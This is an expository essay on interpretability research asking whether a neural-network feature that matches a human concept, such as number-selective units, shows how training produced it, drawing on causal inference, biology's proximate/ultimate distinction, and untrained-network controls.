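# Does a match between model features and human concepts explain how training produced the features?

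## What a feature encodes, what it does and how it arose

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until it performs its task well. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find parts that respond to familiar concepts, such as a number, a month of the year or a part of speech. A match is a measured correspondence between activity in a network and a concept that people recognise. It describes the network as it is now, but researchers sometimes use it to draw conclusions about how or why training produced what they found.

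In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories such as crane, necklace and box turtle. They then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in the last layer of the part that extracts visual features. (A unit is a rough counterpart to a nerve cell that combines its inputs into one number.) In 3,601 of these units, or 9.6%, the response depended on the number of dots. More dots usually means more ink, so some of the images kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and others varied the dots' shapes inside a constant outline. The selective units still responded to number. Each had a preferred number and responded less the further the count was from it.

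The dot images show fairly well what such a unit encodes, at least for dots. It is less clear what the units do in the finished network. Nasr and colleagues fed the units' responses into a second, small network and trained it to judge whether two images held the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the units carry information that another network can use. The test left out the part of the original network that names objects, so it cannot show whether the units help to distinguish a crane from a pelican. On how the units came to exist, Nasr and colleagues write that number selectivity can arise "simply as a by-product of exposure to natural visual stimuli". But the dot images and the matching task were both used on a network that had already seen its photographs, so neither varied that exposure.

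Most interpretability research has studied finished networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has generally prioritized describing learned mechanisms over explaining how and why they form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a network's internal mechanisms as the reason it makes a given prediction. This explains why the network produced that output, but not why it contains those mechanisms. A smaller line of work, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls developmental interpretability, studies the training process itself.

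### How training changes a network

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An image or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results on. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* describes the training of a language model as trillions of tiny tweaks.

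The tweaks follow a rule called gradient descent. The rule requires a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. For sorting photographs, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right category. The loss is 1.61 if that probability was 0.2, and 0.11 if it was 0.9.

A network with a single weight w illustrates the rule. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, the input is 2, the right output is 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². With w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent updates w by subtracting the slope times a chosen learning rate η. With η = 0.05, the first step takes w from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07.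 The steps shrink as w approaches 3, where the slope is zero.

A real network has one slope for every weight, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient, ∇L. With θ standing for all the weights together, one update is

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ).

In practice, each update uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Nasr and colleagues used batches of 256 images and went through their 1.2 million photographs ten times, for a total of roughly 47,000 updates.

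The formula changes the network's weights without referring to cranes or numbers of dots, and the network's features result from those changes. Explaining a feature's origin therefore requires looking at the training set-up, which determined the changes. The set-up consists of the architecture (the number of layers and units, and how they connect), the initial weights, the data and their order, the objective that defines the loss, and the optimiser (the update rule and its settings, such as the learning rate). The number study used a 13-layer network loosely modelled on the visual system, random initial weights, the photographs with their category labels, cross-entropy, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different networks.

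### Features and the tools for finding them

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates two uses of the word "feature", vehicle and content. The content is the thing represented, such as the number four. The vehicle is whatever inside the network represents it, a pattern of activity that responds to some property of the input. It may be one unit, or a direction across many units, which is a weighted sum of their activities. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a feature purely by geometry, so whether it means anything to people needs separate evidence. This helps with questions of origin, because one can ask when a direction in the network took on its present role without assuming that the human label for it is exactly right.

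Two common tools for finding features are probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept off a network's activity. If it succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers treat the entries as features. In *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the dictionary is 64 times as wide as the layer, and only 32 entries may be active at once.

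Ablation and steering test what a feature does. Ablation removes a feature from a trained network, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how the output changes. Steering adds the feature or strengthens it. When Stecher and colleagues removed 51 long-lived features together from a small language model, the loss rose by about 0.9. Removing 52 comparison features that were active about as often left the loss almost unchanged.

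A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved during training. Researchers can apply the same probe or SAE method to a series of checkpoints to track how features change. The finished network alone does not show this history. Two features may look alike at the end of training even though one had been stable since the first 1% of the run and the other appeared late.

### How biologists divide the question

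Biologists have long separated how a trait works from how it came about. In 1961 Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, asked why a warbler had left New Hampshire on a particular night in August. He called the shortening days and a sudden mass of cold air proximate causes. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eater would starve if it stayed for the winter, and that natural selection had, over many generations, given the species a genetic makeup that made it leave. Two years later Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided the field's questions into four: the immediate causation of a behaviour, its development in the individual, its survival value and its evolution. These questions guided behavioural biology for the next five decades, although Taborsky (2014) thinks their influence rested partly on a misunderstanding of the purpose of Tinbergen's article.

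Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, points out that biologists came to use Mayr's pair of terms for two distinctions at once, immediate versus historical causes and mechanism versus adaptive function. Haig recommends dropping "ultimate cause". The same ambiguity arises with networks. Someone who asks "Why does this unit respond to four dots?" may want to know how the unit arose or what it is useful for, and an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to the other.

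Several authors have applied Tinbergen's scheme to machines. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* does so while acknowledging fundamental differences between machines and organisms, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places factors such as training data and architecture under development. Others liken training to evolution, though the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, who argues for that view in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, grants that gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution". Training can be compared to either development or evolution, which is a sign of where the analogy fails. A warbler's own growth is separate from the descent of its species, through which natural selection acts, whereas a network has one training run in which the same updates both build it and fit it to its task.

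Natural selection also works on a varied population whose members reproduce at different rates, while gradient descent alters a single network in a computed direction. How deep this difference goes is debatable. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, and discusses the objection that its variation is not random because the gradient biases it. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network that changes by small random mutations, each accepted or rejected according to its effect on the loss. Averaged over many runs, this process is equivalent to gradient descent. But even this process selects among small weight changes rather than among features. Features are not units of inheritance that compete with one another, and a feature can appear with a weight change that lowered the loss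 for some other reason.

The remaining difference makes networks easier to study. A researcher with enough computing power can repeat training with different photographs, but nobody can repeat the warbler's evolution with milder winters.

### A causal claim compares two set-ups

To say that an ingredient of training caused a feature is to say that changing the ingredient would have changed the chance of getting the feature. In symbols, the claim compares

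P(feature | do(ingredient = a)) with P(feature | do(ingredient = b)).

P is the probability over the random choices that the seed controls, and the bar means "given that". The expression do(ingredient = a) means that someone set the ingredient to a and left the rest of the set-up alone, which differs from finding networks in which it happened to be a. For example, published networks trained on more data also tend to be larger, so a feature that is more common among them might result from the data or from the size.

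Suppose someone trains twenty networks on photographs and twenty on random textures, and counts the feature as present when at least 5% of the units in a network's last layer are number-selective. If 18 of the photograph networks and 3 of the texture networks have the feature, its estimated probabilities are 0.90 and 0.15, and training on photographs rather than textures made a large difference. If the counts are 18 and 17, it made little or no difference. The choice of alternative matters as much as the choice of photographs. "Photographs produced the number units" could be true in comparison with textures and false in comparison with cartoons, so the claim has no definite meaning without a stated alternative.

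Joshi and colleagues use the same notation for finished networks. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Finding that some internal activity predicts refusal is an association. Setting that activity to a chosen value and observing whether refusals change is an intervention, which supports a stronger conclusion. Their rule is that evidence of an association does not justify a claim about the effect of an intervention. Ablation is an intervention, but it sets activity in a network whose training is over. It estimates P(output | do(activity = 0)), which includes no variable from training. Even a perfectly executed ablation can therefore establish what a feature does without giving any estimate of what produced it.

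### Four claims about origin

Statements that a feature "emerged from training" tend to run several claims together. Four of them need different evidence.

The *training claim* is that training produced the feature. The alternatives are that the feature was already present in the initial weights or the input, or that the analysis tool supplied it. A network with random weights still turns different images into different patterns of activity, and some of its units may happen to follow the number of dots. The concept may also be easy to read from the raw pixels. A probe or an SAE is itself a trained network and may have learned the correspondence on its own. Testing the training claim therefore requires comparing trained and untrained weights, with the inputs and the tool kept the same. Training can also account for a feature only in part. Of the features that Stecher and colleagues found to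 persist through training in two language models, about a third (35% in one model and 31% in the other) were already weakly active before the first update, so training may have strengthened them but did not create them from nothing.

The *ingredient claim* is that a particular part of the set-up made the difference. Nasr and colleagues credit the data when they remark on exposure to natural images, but they also attribute the number sense to mechanisms inherent to the visual system, which the network's architecture imitates. Testing these two claims takes separate experiments, one that changes the images and keeps the architecture, and one that changes the architecture and keeps the images. Nasr and colleagues report that their findings were not sensitive to the exact choice of settings such as the number of layers, which is slight evidence about the role of the architecture and no evidence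 about the role of the images. The ingredients may also interact, so that photographs matter in one architecture and make no difference in another.

The *sequence claim* is that the feature formed through particular steps. In earlier models of number perception, units tuned to a particular number develop out of "summation units", whose response rises or falls with the count. Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the units in the last layer were summation units. When they silenced these, the tuned units remained much as before, and they concluded that a network does not need summation units to develop number detectors. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because they silenced the units in the finished network. It shows only that the tuned units do not depend on summation units after training. Summation units could have been common early in training, helped the tuned units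 to form, and then mostly disappeared. Testing this would require checkpoints to see whether they were there, and an experiment during training to see whether they were needed.

Last, the *usefulness claim* is that the feature formed because it lowered the training loss. This can look true by definition, since lowering the loss is all that gradient descent does. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the loss on the current batch is approximately

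ΔL ≈ −η Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ)²,

where ∂L/∂wᵢ is the slope for the weight wᵢ and the sum runs over all the weights. No term in it can raise the loss, so to this approximation every weight moves in a helpful direction. But the terms belong to weights. A feature depends on many weights at once and shares them with other features, so the updates that built a number unit may have paid off entirely through something else those weights do, such as picking out the edges of objects. "By-product" suggests a history of that sort, though it could also mean only that nobody trained the network to count, in which case the units might still have earned their place by helping to recognise objects. Ablation at the end of training does not decide between these histories. A feature that began as a side effect may since have become important, and one that lowered the loss early on may have outlived its use. Evidence for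 the usefulness claim has to concern the period when the feature was forming, and it has to separate the feature's own effect on the loss from the effects of everything that changed along with it.

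## Finished models: what a match shows and what it leaves open

Arguments from a match to an origin usually have two premises, although researchers rarely write them out:

1. A feature in the trained network matches the concept C.
2. The match is too good to be chance.
3. Therefore, training led the network to learn C.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because chance is not the only other explanation. The feature could also have come from the initial weights, the input or the analysis tool. The match would then be genuine and hold up on new data, so a test against chance would not rule out these sources.

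*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. Searches for features can produce false positives in the same way. Nasr and colleagues searched 37,632 units for number detectors. If a test wrongly flags one unit in a hundred, a search of that size will turn up about 376 false detectors. They found 3,601, so chance cannot account for most of them. But correcting for the number of tests would not help with the harder cases that *The Dead Salmons* describes, where effects are "large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network".

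The conclusion also names C as the thing learned, but a match with C is compatible with other descriptions. A unit that prefers four dots might respond to four of anything, to four dots only, or to some visual property that accompanied the number four in the test images. This is non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. New test images can rule out some of these explanations, but they only improve the account of what the unit encodes. The phrase "training led" could still mean any of the four origin claims.

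### Claims that concepts "emerge"

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* that "structured, human-like conceptual representations can emerge purely from language prediction". They showed 67 language models a few descriptions paired with the right words, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. They treated the activity in the next-to-last layer, just before the answer, as the model's representation of the concept.

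Most of the analyses concern Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. The similarity between its representations of two concepts correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are. For FastText, an older method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, the correlation was 0.46. Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food was 91% accurate with Llama's representations and 78% accurate with FastText's. Llama's representations also partly predicted the brain activity of three people who looked at pictures of the objects.

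This is a strong match. To say that it emerged, Xu and colleagues need to show that training produced it, which calls for a comparison with an untrained copy of the same model. Their main comparisons are with FastText and other representations that also came from training, so they leave open how much of the resemblance training added. Training probably added a good deal, because "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" share no important word, and an untrained copy with random weights would be unlikely to give them similar activity. But the comparison with human ratings did not test this.

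"Purely from language prediction" is a claim about two training ingredients, the data and the objective, and only the part about the data is secure. The models had trained only on text, so experience of the physical world cannot be necessary for whatever match they show. Finished models are enough to establish this because we know what their training left out. Xu and colleagues also credit the objective, writing that the convergence of different models on a shared structure "arises naturally from the objective of language prediction". Testing this would require a model with the same architecture and text but a different objective. FastText differs from Llama in all three, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

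The evidence is weak for the usefulness claim, that models acquire human-like concepts because these concepts help them predict words. Models whose representations were more like those of Llama 3 70B did better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models with more training data tended to resemble Llama 3 70B more closely, so scale could explain both the resemblance and the better scores. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that language models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

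### What the standard tools establish

A probe may read information from a network that the network does not use. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with BERT, a language model from which a probe can read parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. Probes of similar capacity also did well when researchers replaced the parts of speech with random labels, which the probes can only have memorised. Removing the information about parts of speech had little effect on BERT's ability to predict words.

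SAEs produce too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use a second language model to label them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe the procedure in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. The second model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The auto-interpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activity. A high score means that the description is a good guide to when the feature is active, but the procedure never measures the feature's effect on the output. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* also argues that an SAE applied to one layer in isolation may find patterns that summarise the layer's activity well but that the network does not use in its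 computation.

Steering measures a feature's effects on the model. Ronge and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Asked for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street, the model normally advised walking. When the researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activity, the model advised walking across the bridge. The later layers evidently responded to the feature in a way that fit its label, at least at that strength. When Ronge and colleagues tried steering a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. Joshi and colleagues add that a direction may steer a model even if it mixes several concepts or works through a pathway the model does not normally use.

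Ablation can understate or overstate a feature's importance. If the output stays the same, another pathway may have compensated for the missing feature, which researchers call the hydra effect. If the output gets worse, the cause may be damage to other features. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues warn in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that a component can seem essential merely because it is entangled with the rest of the network. An ablation with good controls can still establish that the network relies on a feature.

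Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition of representation that requires both kinds of evidence. Part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. Two networks could meet this demanding standard equally well even if one acquired its addition feature early, from arithmetic exercises, and the other late, from ordinary text.

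### Two causal ladders

Joshi and colleagues' distinction between associations and interventions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose hierarchy has a third level, counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Here too, evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Probes and auto-interpretability scores provide associations, while steering and ablation are interventions.

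In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half as a stronger kind of claim than the evidence supported. They call these gaps potential because they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers in the field may use only out of habit.

An interpretability study could reach the top of this ladder without supporting a claim about a feature's origin, because the queries that Joshi and colleagues list, including those about editing weights, all concern a network whose training is over. Claims about origin need a second ladder, with the training set-up as the cause and the feature as the effect. Training some networks on photographs and others on textures is an intervention on this second ladder. A counterfactual would be that a particular network would have lacked its number units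 if it had trained on textures, and researchers can come close to testing this by retraining on textures from the same initial weights. Silencing the number units does not provide even an association between photographs and number units, because it involves only one set of training images.

### Spandrels and vestiges

Biologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised colleagues who broke organisms into separate traits and explained each trait as an adaptation. Their main analogy is St Mark's in Venice, where domes rest on round arches. Between the arches are tapering triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin call spandrels. Each spandrel under the great central dome holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man who represents a biblical river. The arches made the spaces unavoidable, and the artists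 then found a use for them, although the design fits so well that a visitor might suppose the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics. A spandrel in biology is likewise a by-product of something else, even if it has since acquired a use.

Gould and Lewontin objected above all that biologists often accepted an explanation merely because it was consistent with natural selection, even though "plausible stories can always be told". One study had placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive the first time, and the study's explanation was that they had more reason to fear a rival before the eggs were laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the stuffed bird by the second visit. Showing it for the first time after the eggs were laid would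 have distinguished between the two explanations, but nobody had tried this.

In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Saphra makes the same complaint about research on finished networks, calling it "interpretability creationism". Saphra calls untested accounts of why a feature exists "just-so stories", after tales such as how the leopard got its spots. In one of the essay's examples, a language model represents words similarly when they are close together in the grammatical structure of a sentence. The model may have learned that structure, but the similarity might also arise without any grammar, because words like "football" and "match" often occur together.

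The essay lists several histories that may not be visible in a finished network. A feature may be a side effect that never influenced the output. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but not later. It may have depended on an earlier feature, as a complex eye depends on sensitivity to light, or have competed with another feature that would have served the same function.

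Ablation, which tests a component by removing it, can make a vestigial feature look useful. Attention heads determine which other words a language model draws on at each point. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* considers a case in which some heads track grammar early in training but a better representation later replaces them. By then, other parts of the network may have learned to cancel the heads' output. Removing the heads leaves those adjustments with nothing to cancel, so performance falls even though the heads no longer contribute anything. Nasr and colleagues made the opposite mistake when they dismissed summation units, which may have been needed only as a step toward later features, as webbing for gliding might precede wings.

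Training can certainly produce orderly structures that nobody would explain by their use. de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, derived one from the rule of gradient descent. In a chain of two weights the output is w₂w₁x, so the slope for w₁ contains w₂ as a factor, and the slope for w₂ contains w₁. A unit with strong connections on one side therefore tends to gain strength on the other. de Jong and colleagues measure how well connected a unit is by

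r = Ω_in × Ω_out,

where Ω_in is the unit's share of the total weight that enters its layer and Ω_out is its share of the total weight that leaves it. The shares in a layer add up to one, so some units gain at the expense of others. If the initial weights are small and similar, the theory predicts that strong connections will gather into channels running from input to output.

De Jong and colleagues then trained hundreds of small networks on each of four unrelated data sets: artificial clusters, handwritten digits, wine quality and house prices. Channels formed on all four, and broke down when the initial weights varied widely, as predicted. The researchers conclude that the channels arise independently of the data and are "not necessarily involved in the function of the neural network". The channels may have acquired a use, since networks that failed to learn had none, but some networks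 reached high accuracy in conditions that prevent channels from forming. Order in a trained network is therefore poor evidence of purpose, but the result does not make number units any more likely to be by-products, because channels do not match a human concept.

Sometimes a single design choice causes a feature. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) mentions that some networks leave checkerboard patterns in their images because of the step size of one operation in the architecture. The paper calls for a general account of which design choices tend to produce which kinds of feature.

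Gould and Lewontin still regarded natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, and their argument gives no estimate of how many traits, or model features, are by-products. Saphra also doesn't demand a training history for every claim. Studying a finished network is enough to show that a unit responds to a certain property or that some information is accessible. Saphra compares such claims with what was obvious even to ancient people: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke about Aristotle's belief that the brain was a cooling organ, and it shows that a function that seems obvious can be wrong.

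### Six kinds of evidence

The prinia is an African bird whose eggs carry markings unique to each mother. Early naturalists took the markings for camouflage. Charles Swynnerton proposed that they work like a signature, helping a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Saphra uses the dispute to classify evidence by whether it concerns a finished product or its development, and by whether it is observational, correlational or causal. The table applies this scheme to number units. Only the observational entry for a finished network is an actual result, and the other entries are invented illustrations.

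| | Finished network | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Some units prefer four dots. | Number units appear shortly before the network improves at sorting photographs. |
| Correlational | Across many networks, those with more number units sort photographs better. | Across many runs, those in which number units appear earlier also improve earlier. |
| Causal | Silencing the number units makes the network worse at sorting photographs. | Preventing number units from forming makes the network worse at learning to sort photographs. |

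The camouflage theory rested on observation of finished eggs. The evidence for Swynnerton's explanation includes a correlation between being favoured by parasites and laying eggs with more individual markings. Some host species have also spread to islands without parasites, where their eggs lost their intricate markings over generations. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* counts this natural experiment as causal evidence about development.

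It also counts a comparison of continents as developmental. Egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia than in Europe, where nest parasites have a shorter history. Calling this developmental is generous, because Europe's birds are not an early version of Africa's. The comparison resembles a correlation across separate training runs more than a series of checkpoints from one run.

Saphra designed the scheme for questions about what a structure contributes to a network's abilities, such as whether attention to grammar helps a language model become grammatical. The structure is the cause in those questions, but in a training or ingredient claim the feature is the effect, so an experiment has to change something that came before it. Preventing number units from forming during training would show what the network needs them for, but finding out whether the units need photographs to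 form would require replacing the photographs.

### Inference to the best explanation

The best defence of the original argument is that it was never meant as a proof. Scientists often accept the hypothesis that best explains their observations, and "the network learned the concept because it was useful" may explain a match better than anything else on offer. Bayes' rule makes it possible to check how much support this provides. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

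P(H₁ | match) / P(H₂ | match) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(match | H₁) / P(match | H₂)].

The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the match are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If both hypotheses make the match equally probable, the odds don't change, even if that probability is high.

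In an invented example, a language model has a feature that is active on the names of months. The feature may have formed because it helped the model predict dates, or as a by-product of changes that helped the model in other ways. Suppose the probability of the match is 0.9 under the first history and 0.8 under the second, but only 0.001 if the feature had nothing to do with months and fit by chance.

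| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the match | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for dates | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| By-product | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The probability that the feature formed because it was useful has more than doubled, but the probability that it formed as a by-product has risen almost as much. Both increases came from a fall in the probability of chance. The odds between the two histories have therefore changed by a factor of only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Ten independent matches of the same kind would change them by a factor of 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, but ten features of one network are unlikely to be independent.

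A defender can reply that usefulness was more probable from the start, since gradient descent lowers the loss. That may be right, but then the conclusion rests on prior knowledge about training, and the match adds little. The defender can also dispute the 0.8, which is the more productive reply because researchers can estimate such probabilities by training networks with known histories.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the next-to-last layer. Training on the easy feature first led to very similar representations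 to training on both from the start, since a network learns the easy feature first either way. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The easy feature's dominance therefore barely helps us tell whether a network trained on it first or on both together, but an unusually small gap would be some evidence that the hard feature came first.

The experiment also gives a reason for caution in interpreting a strong match. The two features mattered equally to the networks' task, so a feature can dominate a layer because it was simple or learned early rather than because it was important. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that comparisons based on patterns of similarity, which Xu and colleagues used to compare models, can therefore direct attention to only some of the features a system uses.

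A match is strong evidence for one history of a feature when the rival histories make the match improbable. Anthropic's researchers reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of that model's features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. A single feature might respond to the bridge's name in English and Japanese and to photographs of it. The pixels don't resemble the letters, and random weights would be unlikely to connect them. If the measurement is sound, such a match is excellent evidence for the training claim. It also supports a modest ingredient claim, that the training data linked the name to the pictures in some way. It is much weaker evidence that the feature formed because it lowered the loss, since a by-product could show the same pattern.

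A more specific claim about what went into a model's training needs a more unusual match to support it. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that do not exist, because a rival's map that shows the same street is probably a copy. Similarly, if an invented town appeared in only one of a model's training sources, a feature for that town would be strong evidence that the model had learned from that source.

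## Untrained networks as controls

The most direct way to test whether training produced a feature is to look for it in an untrained network. A researcher gives the same architecture random weights, runs the same inputs through it and repeats the analysis. The untrained network serves the same purpose as the placebo group in a drug trial, which shows how many patients recover without the drug.

A trained model helps to estimate the probability of finding a feature when the weights are trained, P(feature | do(weights = trained)). The untrained control helps to estimate the same probability when the weights are random, P(feature | do(weights = random)). If the two are about equal, finding the feature in the trained network is no evidence that training produced it. Training may still have destroyed the features that the random weights supplied and built others that pass the same test, but showing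 this would require separate evidence.

A control result also applies only to the test that was run. A random network that passes a test for number units may still fail a more demanding one, such as the test for a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### Number units in a random network

The number detectors that Nasr and colleagues found are a good subject for a control because the researchers used a precise criterion to identify them. They tested the network on 336 images, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three kinds of image. Two of the three kinds controlled for properties such as area and outline. For each unit, the researchers ran a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a response into parts due to the number, the kind of image, and the interaction between them. They counted a unit as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither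 the kind of image nor the interaction did.

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) applied this criterion to the same architecture with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. With the same number of images, 12.8% of the units in the untrained network were number-selective, compared with 9.6% in the network trained on photographs. The untrained units also had the response curves that Nasr and colleagues had likened to those of neurons in the monkey brain.

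Therefore, neither the selective units nor their resemblance to monkey neurons is evidence for the training claim. The difference between 12.8% and 9.6% also does not show that training removes number units, because a different seed or range of initial weights might have given a different figure.

Zhang and Wu then repeated the analysis with more images. They also trained the same architecture on 9,600 dot images to classify which of the 16 numbers each one showed. The trained network classified 95.6% of new images of the same kind correctly.

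| Network | Selective units at first | With more test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 9.6% | about 2% with 960 images, none with 3,840 |
| Untrained | 12.8% | rapid fall to a very small share |
| Trained on number | 68.4% | about 60% with 4,800 images |

For the network trained on number, the control supports the claim that training produced the features, because most of the network's units pass a test that almost no untrained unit passes. But those units encode something narrower than the concept of number. When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in object size by half, the network's accuracy fell to 64.2%, although it remained high for up to four objects.

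### Why the units disappeared

Zhang and Wu conclude that the network trained on photographs has no number sense, and that 336 images were too few for a network with so many units. The small number of images is an incomplete explanation, because the analysis tests each unit separately. A threshold of p < 0.01 produces false positives in about 1% of cases however many images there are. If the units' responses did not depend on the number of dots or the kind of image, about 1% of the units should have passed even the largest test, but none did.

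The fall is probably explained by the other half of the criterion, which requires that the kind of image have no significant effect on a unit. A small test often misses a small effect. If the variance due to the kind of image were one hundredth of the random variance among images of the same kind and number, an analysis of 336 images would miss the effect about 84% of the time, and the unit could count as number-selective. An analysis of 3,840 images would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. The larger test therefore shows that hardly any units respond to number alone, though many may still respond to number along with something else, such as the size or spacing of the dots.

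Later work casts more doubt on the criterion. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama built networks based on the one in the original number study and trained them on images of everyday objects such as bottles and donuts. The networks learned to name the objects, report their number, or do both. With 16,000 test images, only 0.39% of the units were number-selective in the network that named objects, and 0.05% in the one that reported their number. Yet the number-trained network did well at its task, even with objects absent from its training images.

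A count of selective units is thus a poor measure of whether a network represents number. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across many units, none of which is a number detector on its own. They cite an experiment by Chapalain and colleagues in which a decoder read number from an object-trained network more accurately after the researchers left out the number-selective units.

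### Features that are real but not learned

Jang, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, in South Korea, drew a different conclusion from the same kind of result. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), they shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. These layers detect local visual patterns. The team also found units tuned to particular numbers, but they regard the tuning as real, and as a possible explanation of why newborn animals can tell quantities apart. KAIST presents the team's full 2021 study as evidence that innate abilities can arise from the statistical complexity of the connections between layers, without any learning.

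The team traced the tuning to a mixture of units whose activity rises with the number of dots and units whose activity falls. Suppose a rising unit responds to 1, 4 and 16 dots with activities of 1, 6 and 7, and a falling unit responds with 8, 7 and 1. A unit in the next layer that adds the two has activities of 9, 13 and 8, so it prefers four dots. Random weights will produce some of these combinations by chance. Nasr and colleagues thought number detectors did not need "summation units", but this mixture requires them, because the rising and falling units are summation units.

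The KAIST team and Zhang and Wu disagree mainly about what the units encode. Zhang and Wu are right that these networks contain almost no number units if such a unit must respond only to number. But the KAIST team has a good case if a unit only has to carry usable information about number, and a unit that is also slightly sensitive to area would then still qualify. On either view, such tuning can exist without training, so Nasr and colleagues' observation of it cannot show that exposure to photographs produced it.

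Shuffling a trained network's weights is a slightly different control from drawing new ones. Shuffling destroys the arrangement that training produced but keeps the weights' sizes, which also came from training. Jang and colleagues, who shuffled AlexNet's weights, therefore removed only part of what it had learned. Zhang and Wu avoided this problem by drawing their networks' weights directly from a random number generator.

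Some of the same researchers found units selective for faces in randomly initialised networks, and propose that this selectivity, too, can arise without training (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*). A face seems a much more specific concept than a number of dots, so we can't rely on intuition to tell which features need training.

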